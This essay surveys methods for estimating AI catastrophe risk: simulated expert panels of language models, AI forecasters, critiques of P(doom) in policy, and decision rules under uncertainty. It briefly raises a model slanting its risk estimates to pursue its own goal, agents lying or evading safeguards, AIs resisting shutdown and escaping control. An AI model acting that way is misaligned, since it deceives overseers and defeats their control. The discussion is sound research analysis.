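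In *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, a report on a workshop with 22 experts, Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) find no consensus on how AI risk models should be structured. They also warn that most current models treat their factors as independent without good reason. An AI that is good at writing malicious software, for example, is probably also good at hiding it. Suppose an attack has ten steps, each with a 70% chance of success. The attack succeeds 2.8% of the time if the steps are independent, but 70% of the time if the same skill determines all ten, so that they succeed or fail together. Two experts who agree on the probability of every step could therefore differ by a factor of about 25 on the probability of the whole attack, because they disagree about whether the steps are independent.

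Murray and colleagues partly dealt with this by asking experts for the probability of each step given the previous one. But the number of possible links between factors grows quickly, from 10 pairs among five factors to 45 among ten, and experts would struggle to estimate them all. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) also finds that published attempts to quantify AI risks tend to overlook such links.

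Jackson and colleagues recommend building several models with different structures, much as earthquake analysts put rival assumptions on separate branches of a logic tree. If the results differ, comparing them shows which assumptions matter most. Models that give different estimates of the total damage may still show that the same defence would reduce it most, which is enough for many decisions. But a regulator who wants to ban systems above a certain level of risk needs an upper bound on the total, and a model that covers only a few kinds of attack gives at best a lower bound.

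The approach works best when people already agree on the steps. Murray and colleagues took theirs from MITRE ATT&CK, a catalogue of attack methods widely used by security specialists. Jackson and colleagues point out that no equivalent exists for loss of control over AI. To model that danger, Ana and Ben would first have to agree on a sequence of events that has never happened, and Ben doesn't accept the kind of argument they would need to construct one. They would also have no past catastrophes to check the finished model against.

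### Language models as panellists

Because expert panels are slow and expensive, some researchers have replaced the experts with language models. Lorenz and Fritz's version, Scalable Delphi, gives one model five invented identities, such as a malware analyst and a compliance officer. Each "expert" writes an estimate with reasons, another copy of the model summarises the responses, and the "experts" revise their estimates.

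Nobody can check an estimate of future risk directly, so Lorenz and Fritz tested the method on related questions with known answers. They asked panels to predict an AI system's score on a cybersecurity benchmark, given other systems' scores. With the more advanced models they tested, GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.1, the predictions were off by about five percentage points on average and correlated strongly with the true scores (0.91 to 0.98). On two of the three benchmarks, the correlation turned negative when they withheld the names of the AI systems and the benchmark, so the panels were using that information. On one benchmark, the largest errors came when a system had outperformed all the others the panel had seen, which is also the situation of anyone estimating the danger from a future AI.

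They also compared the simulated panels with human ones. In an earlier study, two groups of human experts had estimated how likely attackers were to succeed at creating malware with AI's help, and their averages differed by 16.6 percentage points. GPT-5.1 came within 5 points of one group, and Claude Opus 4.1 within 12.8. Close agreement with a human panel is therefore weak evidence of accuracy unless that panel is known to be right. When the simulated experts repeated the 2018 ice-sheet study, their median estimate for 2050 under strong warming was about 65 mm, roughly half the human experts' 120 mm.

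A simulated panel is easy to question and to run again. Both models' estimates of the size of ransom payments were far lower than the human experts'. The instructions gave the share of victims who pay (30%) and the average payment ($550,000). The written reasoning showed that most of the simulated experts had multiplied the two and started from $165,000, even though the question was only about victims who pay. In a rerun with clearer wording, GPT-5.1's estimates came within 6% of the human median.

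The invented identities made little difference. On the ransomware questions, experts with different identities but the same underlying model differed by 2.4 percentage points in the first round and by 0.5 points after reading the summary. Experts with the same identity but different underlying models differed by 4.8 points in the first round and 4.4 afterwards. In the malware study, replacing the five specialists with five copies of a generic "superforecaster" changed the results by 3 points or less.

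Simulated experts probably do not reproduce the differences between disciplines. Telling a model to reason like a compliance officer changes its vocabulary more than what it treats as evidence. However, the tests were not designed to measure this, because all the identities on a panel came from neighbouring specialities. A better test would simulate the economists and AI experts who forecast different growth rates for the same rapid AI progress, or the sceptics and concerned participants of 2023, whose answers to many conditional questions are public. If the simulated groups agreed where the real ones had disagreed, a panel of language models would hide the question behind their disagreement even before anyone pooled the forecasts.

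Murray and colleagues used simulated experts for the eight attacks that their human panel did not cover. On the ransomware attack, which both panels assessed, the simulated experts agreed closely with the humans about probabilities but estimated quantities up to 70% lower. These differences multiplied, making the humans' estimate of the total increase in risk as much as ten times higher, or more.

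For two of the nine attacks, the simulated experts' answers implied that the AI of 2025 had made the world safer. They expected AI tools to get in skilled attackers' way, but the width of their ranges also mattered. For quantities, the model calculates the mean as

mean = (lowest + 4 × best guess + highest) / 6

If the best guess for damage is $1 million and the range is $0.5 million to $10 million, the mean, or expected damage, is $2.4 million. If a simulated expert keeps the same best guess but lowers the top of the range to $1.5 million, the expected damage falls to $1 million. Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact figures to make decisions.

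### AI forecasters and unprecedented questions

AI has become very good at ordinary forecasting. In *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, Alexander (2026) reports that specialised AI forecasters now match or beat the best humans on questions about events such as elections, and that general-purpose models are about six months behind. AI can now produce a good forecast quickly and at low cost, where a team of superforecasters once needed weeks.

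AI's skill at conditional forecasts is less clear, and both risk models and the search for cruxes depend on such forecasts. When the Forecasting Research Institute tested AI systems about a year earlier, they did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones. Experts told Alexander that the systems were probably still behind top superforecasters. The institute expects better measurements within months.

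Questions about causes are harder still. A forecast that the economy will be weak if the opposition wins an election may only reflect the fact that weak economies help the opposition win. The institute is studying this problem with Freeciv, a computer strategy game. Researchers can reload a saved game, change one decision, and play it many times to see what difference the decision makes, which they cannot do with the arrival of advanced AI.

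AI systems that make forecasts have also tended to underestimate AI, as the best human forecasters have. In the summer of 2026, both groups gave a 5% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize problem that year, and AI solved one in November. Skill at forecasting ordinary questions evidently does not carry over fully to questions about AI, and questions about extinction are less like ordinary ones than questions about mathematics are.

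Jackson and colleagues raise the problem that a language model estimating the danger from AI is judging systems like itself, and a more capable model might recognise the purpose of the question and slant its answer. More accurate forecasting would not remove this problem. If such a model gave a much lower risk than human experts do, it might have better evidence, it might have learned to be cautious about giving high estimates, or it might be pursuing a goal of its own. Its written reasons could look the same in all three cases.

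## Scholars who reject AI risk probabilities, and what they agreed with their opponents

Some scholars think governments should not use any probability of extinction from AI, whether it comes from an expert panel, a tournament or a language model. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two computer scientists at Princeton University, make this case in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024). They argue that a government that limits people's freedom owes them an explanation, and that nobody can explain where the numbers for AI come from. They don't mind researchers or companies making such forecasts. They also largely agree with *In Continued Defense Of Non-Frequentist Probabilities*, in which Scott Alexander of Astral Codex Ten defends giving probabilities to unique events such as a Mars landing.

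### Three ways to justify a number

According to Narayanan and Kapoor, a forecaster can convince a sceptic in only three ways. The first is to count similar events, as an insurer does with car accidents. For extinction from AI, forecasters have used animal extinctions, the Industrial Revolution and deadly accidents as comparisons. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that none of these shows whether anyone can build superintelligent AI or would lose control of it. They accept that choosing a comparison always takes some judgment, but say that an insurer who picks a different set of drivers might change the estimate by only 20%.

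A forecaster can also rely on a tested theory. Nobody has seen an asteroid cause a global catastrophe, but astronomers have recorded thousands of small impacts and can extrapolate from them to large ones. Physicists can use data from nuclear tests to estimate how big an impact must be to darken the sky and ruin harvests. Narayanan and Kapoor see nothing comparable for AI, where the main unknowns are how the technology will progress and how people will govern it.

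Finally, forecasters can ask others to trust their track record. Narayanan and Kapoor use a thought experiment to show why this fails for very unlikely events. Forecasters F and G both know the true probability of everything they forecast, and these probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1. F reports them exactly. G does too, but never goes below 1%, so G gives even a one-in-a-million event a probability of 1%. With the logarithmic score, which depends on the logarithm of the probability given to what happened, each would need to make about 100 million forecasts before F had a 95% chance of scoring better. With the Brier score, each would need to make about a trillion.

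These figures are so large partly because F and G answer different questions, and very few of those questions are about long shots. If they answered the same questions, a rough calculation for the logarithmic score gives a figure of about 100,000, or about 1,000 if every true probability were below 1%. An organiser could therefore catch people who exaggerate small risks by asking about many long shots that resolve soon. But judging those long shots well would not show that someone can also judge extinction from AI, so the problem of finding similar events remains.

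Narayanan and Kapoor also suspect that the published estimates are too high. People who join AI research tend to believe that AI can change the world, and many forecasters belong to communities that worry about extinction. The logarithmic score gives an infinite penalty to anyone who says 0% for something that happens, so an unsure forecaster has a reason to guess high. Narayanan and Kapoor leave aside reasons why estimates might be too low, because they think the burden of proof falls on those who want restrictions. They add that if any figures deserve trust, the superforecasters' do. That view looks weaker now that superforecasters have underestimated AI progress by more than AI experts did.

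Their argument about explanation doesn't depend on any of this. It resembles IARC's refusal to use confidential studies of glyphosate, which is a rule about what officials can defend in public. Someone can accept such a rule and still think the danger is high.

### Does refusing a number avoid one?

The usual reply is that a government cannot avoid acting as if it had a probability. Suppose it is considering a safety measure and cares only about costs and losses. Then the measure is worth taking if the probability of disaster is above

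break-even probability = cost of the measure / (share of the risk it removes × loss from the disaster)

If a measure costs $20 billion and would halve the risk of a disaster that costs $10 trillion, it breaks even when the probability of the disaster is 0.4%. A government that rejects the measure as too expensive is acting as if the probability were lower than that, even if it has refused to look at any forecast. In Astral Codex Ten's *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy*, Alexander mocks the argument that because we have no idea what will happen, "it'll be fine".

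The reply is sound but incomplete, because a government may reject a measure for other reasons, such as doubting that it would work or thinking that it violates people's rights. Narayanan and Kapoor still think governments should act, and they recommend policies that suit a range of risk estimates and would help even if the risk were negligible.

A range of probabilities is often enough to make a decision. If the measure cost $5 billion, its break-even probability would be 0.1%, and both camps from the 2023 collaboration would support it, because their estimates were 20% and 0.12%. If it cost $20 billion, the break-even probability would be 0.4%, and only the camp with the higher estimate would support it.

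Narayanan and Kapoor's argument is weaker when they add that restricting AI development is unnecessary and would probably increase the risk of extinction. In a comment on their newsletter, then called AI Snake Oil, Aryeh Englander asked how they could know this if the risk is so uncertain. He also asked why policies should have to be helpful if the risk is negligible but not if it is high. These questions are hard to answer because they are based on Narayanan and Kapoor's premises.

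Another reader pointed out that the probability of disaster depends on what people do to prevent it. If we were certain to deflect any dangerous asteroid, the probability of a collision would be close to zero, but we would still need to do the deflecting. We can estimate the asteroid risk if nobody acts, but there is no obvious baseline for AI, because companies try to make their systems controllable in order to sell them. Two people who both say 10% may be assuming very different amounts of effort to prevent disaster.

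Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the most pessimistic writers on AI, has a similar complaint. In *Yudkowsky on “Don’t use p(doom)”*, he asks for probabilities conditional on what people do, and warns that people who give the same probability may have "wildly different models".

### Cotra on courts and climate science

Ajeya Cotra is much more worried about AI than Narayanan and Kapoor are, but she has more sympathy for their argument than most people who share her worry. *Science and speculation* (Cotra 2026) compares science to a court. A court will ignore a rumour about where a suspect was on the night of a crime, even though the rumour may be good evidence. Science also excludes useful evidence, which makes it slow. In 1896, for example, Svante Arrhenius estimated the warming that carbon dioxide from human activity would cause, roughly eighty years before scientists reached anything like a consensus.

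In return, people with very different starting beliefs can accept the result, because the evidence has to be strong enough to overwhelm those differences. The rules also offer some protection against bias and conflicts of interest. Cotra expects that if governments relaxed them, they would be more likely to ban vaccines than to regulate AI carefully.

This view separates what a person may believe from what a government may act on. Ben could privately agree with Ana that the risk is 23% and still think a law should rest only on the evidence that supports 3%. None of the surveys and tournaments asked experts whether their figure was a private belief or one they would defend as a basis for law.

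Even so, Cotra thinks there is a serious chance that these norms will get people killed, because AI is changing faster than scientists can study it. In 2025 METR published a randomised trial in which AI tools seemed to slow experienced programmers down. When METR began testing tools from later that year, the trial no longer worked as designed, because some participants dropped out or changed the tasks they worked on rather than risk doing their usual work without AI.

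Cotra still hopes that scientists will agree in time to justify serious technical standards. They have far more to study than they did a decade ago, including thousands of public examples of AI agents that lied, cheated or got around safeguards. Cotra doesn't say how likely scientists are to agree.

The example of Arrhenius is persuasive partly because we know that he was right. In *The Doom Franchise*, the computer scientist Ben Recht (2026) prefers the example of Paul Ehrlich, whose book *The Population Bomb* predicted that the world would run out of food in the 1970s. Recht adds that computer simulations later gave such warnings an "illusory objectivity". Arrhenius's and Ehrlich's arguments were both speculative when they appeared, and a rule loose enough to accept Arrhenius's early on might well have accepted Ehrlich's too. Knowing how often warnings of this kind have proved correct would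 be more useful than either example.

Cotra's comparison also leaves room for a compromise, since courts require different standards of proof for different decisions. They require proof beyond reasonable doubt to convict someone of a crime, but they decide most civil cases on the balance of probabilities. They can also order a temporary halt on weaker evidence if waiting might do irreparable harm. A government could similarly require less evidence to introduce a reporting rule, which it can repeal, than to ban a technology.

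### P(doom) in public

In September 2026 Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, wrote on X that there was a more than 10% chance of AI killing all humans within the next decade. Many people call such a figure P(doom). Shendruk (2026), in *Stop trusting the extinction math*, objected that the number gives the claim unearned scientific authority. Shendruk's article also changes Hubinger's "within the next decade" to "by 2030".

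Valentine (2026), in *Probability, in public communication, is not just "a report of subjective uncertainty"*, observes that most probabilities people read come from weather forecasts, surgical records or polls. People reasonably assume that an expert's figure also comes from an established procedure, which is partly why the number misleads them. If a financial adviser told you that your savings had a 0.05% chance of disappearing and later admitted to guessing, you would feel deceived, even if the guess was sincere.

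In *The problem with P(doom)* (2026), the economist Tim Harford asks what such a forecast is for, since people make predictions to start a conversation, attract attention or build a reputation, as well as to make decisions. He retells a story about a mainframe maker whose planners carefully forecast world demand for computing power. The forecast might have been perfectly accurate and still useless, because the planners had not considered that people would do their computing on laptops and game consoles. An accurate P(doom) could be useless in the same way. A government that knew the figure was 10% would still not know whether to prepare for an engineered pandemic or for AI systems that resist being switched off.

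Harford's criticism applies mainly to numbers given without conditions or reasons. The 2023 collaboration and the standing panel collected both conditions and reasons. Harford also describes a newer project involving Tetlock, the Automatic AI Risks Outlook, in which AI forecasters estimate the chance of AI disasters of many sizes, from a thousand deaths to the death of a tenth of humanity. They put the chance of the largest disaster at less than 0.5% by 2030 and less than 5% by 2050.

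Harford suggests that we may be able to learn something about the larger disasters from the smaller ones, which we can observe. The blogger titotal, in *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, doubts that this works for AI. A trend based on deaths from AI so far would probably imply a tiny chance of extinction, but it would describe today's systems, and people are worried about future ones. Large asteroids obey the same physics as small ones, whereas a much more capable AI might behave differently. The project can show who is good at forecasting small AI disasters, but anyone will still need a theory to extrapolate from those to the death of 800 million people.

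### Eleven points of agreement

In April 2025 two widely read works presented opposite pictures of the future. *AI 2027*, by Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland, Thomas Larsen and others, is a scenario in which AI transforms the world within a few years. Narayanan and Kapoor's *AI as Normal Technology* argues that AI will spread gradually, as electricity and the internet did. That July, people from both sides spent two days at a workshop looking for a strong disagreement about the near future and were surprised not to find one. Nicholas Carlini, a computer scientist who had taken part, then brought the two groups together to write down what they agreed on.

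In *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, Kapoor, Narayanan and colleagues (2025) list eleven points of agreement. Several concern "strong AGI", meaning AI that can learn, adapt, work independently and cooperate at least as well as the best humans, but faster and more cheaply. They expect AI to behave like a normal technology until strong AGI exists, with people moving to other tasks as AI takes over some of theirs, and industries adopting it slowly. They agree that the result will not be normal at all if companies develop and deploy strong AGI within the next decade.

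The two sides disagree about whether strong AGI will arrive soon, but largely agree about what it would mean. This is close to the ideal crux that the 2023 collaboration looked for and didn't find. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that strong AGI within a decade would mean their view had failed. They don't expect it because they think developers cannot build such a system in a laboratory and will need slow feedback from the real world. The *AI 2027* group expects progress to speed up sharply once AI can do AI research by itself. This group fears that by the time it is clear who is right, people may be unable to control the system, so the two sides are working on measurements that could show it earlier.

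Some of the agreement depends on loose wording. Everyone accepted that strong AGI would "probably" not arrive before 2029, but Kokotajlo, Larsen and Lifland of *AI 2027* did so "only barely". Their median dates were 2030, 2033 and 2035 respectively. Someone with a median of 2030 could easily give a 40% chance of arrival before 2029, while Narayanan and Kapoor do not expect it any time soon. Both positions fit the word "probably", which hides the difference between them as an average would.

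The two sides also agreed that in early 2029 AI would still be unable to discover new science independently. But by October 2026 AI had solved hundreds of open problems in mathematics. One could object that people chose the problems, or that mathematics isn't science, but the forecast already looks far too cautious.

The other six points are about safety and policy. Kapoor and colleagues agree that nobody has solved alignment and that people should treat every AI system as possibly misaligned. They would not let current AI control critical systems such as nuclear weapons or data centres. They want independent audits, protection for whistleblowers and more technical expertise in government. They think the spread of AI through the economy is generally good, and that rapid advances made in secret by a company would be dangerous.

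None of this required them to agree on the risk of catastrophe, and the essay doesn't give a probability for it. They looked for actions that were "sensible in any possible future world". For example, people who expect superintelligence can use an audit to find dangerous systems, and people who don't can still use it to find ordinary faulty products.

The list does not include a pause in AI development or limits on how capable a system may be. Narayanan and Kapoor had already rejected restrictions on development in 2024. The size of the risk matters much more for these measures because they cost more. The two sides also disagree about how much alignment research matters. Narayanan and Kapoor think other controls can manage AI without it, while the *AI 2027* authors expect those controls to fail as AI becomes increasingly superhuman.

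A pooled probability would have been a compromise between the two worldviews, and neither side wanted one. Narayanan and Kapoor explain in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* why a "middle ground" is hard to find. The joint essay instead lists measures that each side can support without changing its views.

### What an argument map shows

The joint essay required months of cooperation between willing opponents. Koçak and colleagues' study of the Lex Fridman podcast shows that an observer can learn a lot without such cooperation. It sorts guests' premises into facts, forecasts, causal claims, definitions and values.

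The transcripts cover 491 episodes up to March 2026. Two language models independently extract each guest's conclusions about AI and the premises behind them, both stated and unstated, and a third model produces the final version. For each pair of opposing conclusions, the models check whether one person could consistently hold both. If not, they look for the premises that clash. They then set aside any clash that would disappear if the speakers settled another one, which leaves the roots of the disagreement.

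On existential risk, causal claims were the largest group of roots. Optimists tend to see AI as something people design and can therefore control, while pessimists expect it to develop abilities and goals that nobody planned. On jobs, forecasts were the largest group, at 48%. Arguments about AI companions involved values as well as measurable effects. Eugenia Kuyda, whose company makes one, said that 80% of conversations with it made users feel better. In another episode, the neuroscientist Andrew Huberman objected to AI in relationships because he valued real human contact more, and better measurements of users' moods would not answer that objection.

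Koçak and colleagues had two people check the extracted arguments, and both accepted 196 of 200 without reservation. For the comparisons, on which the main finding depends, they report how often the models agreed. On existential risk, both models found the clash in the final version 74% of the time, and they located it in exactly the same premises 60% of the time. The 9,182 pairs on existential risk came from only 87 optimistic conclusions and 106 pessimistic ones, so a single argument could appear about a hundred times. Koçak and colleagues allowed for this repetition when calculating their margins of error, but they could not allow for the fact that most guests never had a chance to answer each other.

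Disputes about evidence are difficult to find in the totals, though readers can see them in the full arguments. The investor Marc Andreessen dismissed arguments for existential risk because they offer no testable hypothesis, while Yudkowsky described a specific way an AI could escape human control. The models classified one root of this disagreement as factual and the other as causal, but Koçak and colleagues comment that the two men partly disagree about "what kind of claim is admissible as evidence". In a few other cases that didn't fit the scheme, they classified disputes about valid evidence as disputes about values.

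A pooled figure of 10% lets an official compare AI with other dangers and calculate whether a measure is worth its cost, but it does not show what to investigate. An argument map can help researchers decide that. For example, one root of the disagreement between LeCun and Yampolskiy was whether well-behaved AI systems could stop a rogue one before it did irreversible damage, which researchers can begin to test with existing systems. But the map does not show how likely any argument is to be right. Koçak and colleagues found 14 arguments in which a superintelligent AI pursues goals that leave no place for humans, and 10 in which there is no credible path to superintelligence soon. These counts show what guests of one podcast like to discuss, so it would be a mistake to use them as odds.

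### Choosing without an agreed probability

A government that has only a range of probabilities can still compare its options. In the following invented example, a disaster would cost $10 trillion, and the two probability estimates come from the sceptics and the concerned participants in 2023. The expected total, in billions of dollars, is the cost of the measure plus the loss multiplied by the remaining probability of disaster.

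| Option | Cost | Share of the risk removed | Expected total at 0.12% | Expected total at 20% | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No new measure | 0 | 0% | 12 | 2,000 | 500 |
| Audits and reporting | 1 | 10% | 11.8 | 1,801 | 301 |
| Restrictions on development | 500 | 50% | 506 | 1,500 | 494 |

Audits are better than doing nothing at both probabilities, so both camps should support them. Most of the policies in the joint essay are of this kind. Choosing between audits and restrictions is harder, because restrictions are better only if the probability is above about 12.5%.

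One rule is to choose the option with the best result in the worst case. The worst case is a probability of 20%, so this rule favours restrictions. Another rule is to minimise the largest regret, meaning how much more an option is expected to cost than the best option at the same probability. Restrictions would cost $494 billion more than audits if the sceptics were right, and audits would cost $301 billion more than restrictions if the concerned camp were right. The largest regret is smaller for audits, so this rule favours them.

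Neither rule needs an agreed probability, but both depend on which estimates the government takes seriously. Adding an estimate of 30% would raise the largest regret from choosing audits to $701 billion, and the second rule would then favour restrictions too. Whoever decides which estimates are credible therefore has much the same power as whoever sets the weights in a pool. The IPCC made a similar judgment when it chose which low-confidence projections to include in its wider range for sea level.

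The value a government puts on the disaster matters just as much. Narayanan and Kapoor worry that if people count all the future lives that extinction would prevent, even a minute probability will seem to justify any measure. In the example, raising the loss from $10 trillion to $1 quadrillion would lower the break-even point for restrictions from 12.5% to 0.125%, which is almost exactly the sceptics' estimate.

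In *How to tempt fate without inviting catastrophe*, the philosopher Pritchard proposes judging a risk by how easily the disaster could happen, with probability as only part of the assessment. Alex Honnold was very unlikely to fall when he climbed El Capitan without a rope, but the climb was still very risky because one small slip would have killed him. For AI, this would mean asking how many safeguards would have to fail before a disaster, and adding more wherever a single failure could cause one. An engineer can often do this without estimating a probability. The two camps would still disagree about whether a given safeguard could stop a system more intelligent than its designers.

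The same disagreement affects the table's third column, which relies on knowing how much of the risk each measure would remove. Restrictions on development might halve the risk if the danger comes from a few large companies that obey the law, but do very little if it comes from a model that anyone can copy. Two officials who agreed on a 20% chance of disaster could therefore choose different measures, and they would have to compare their arguments to find out why.
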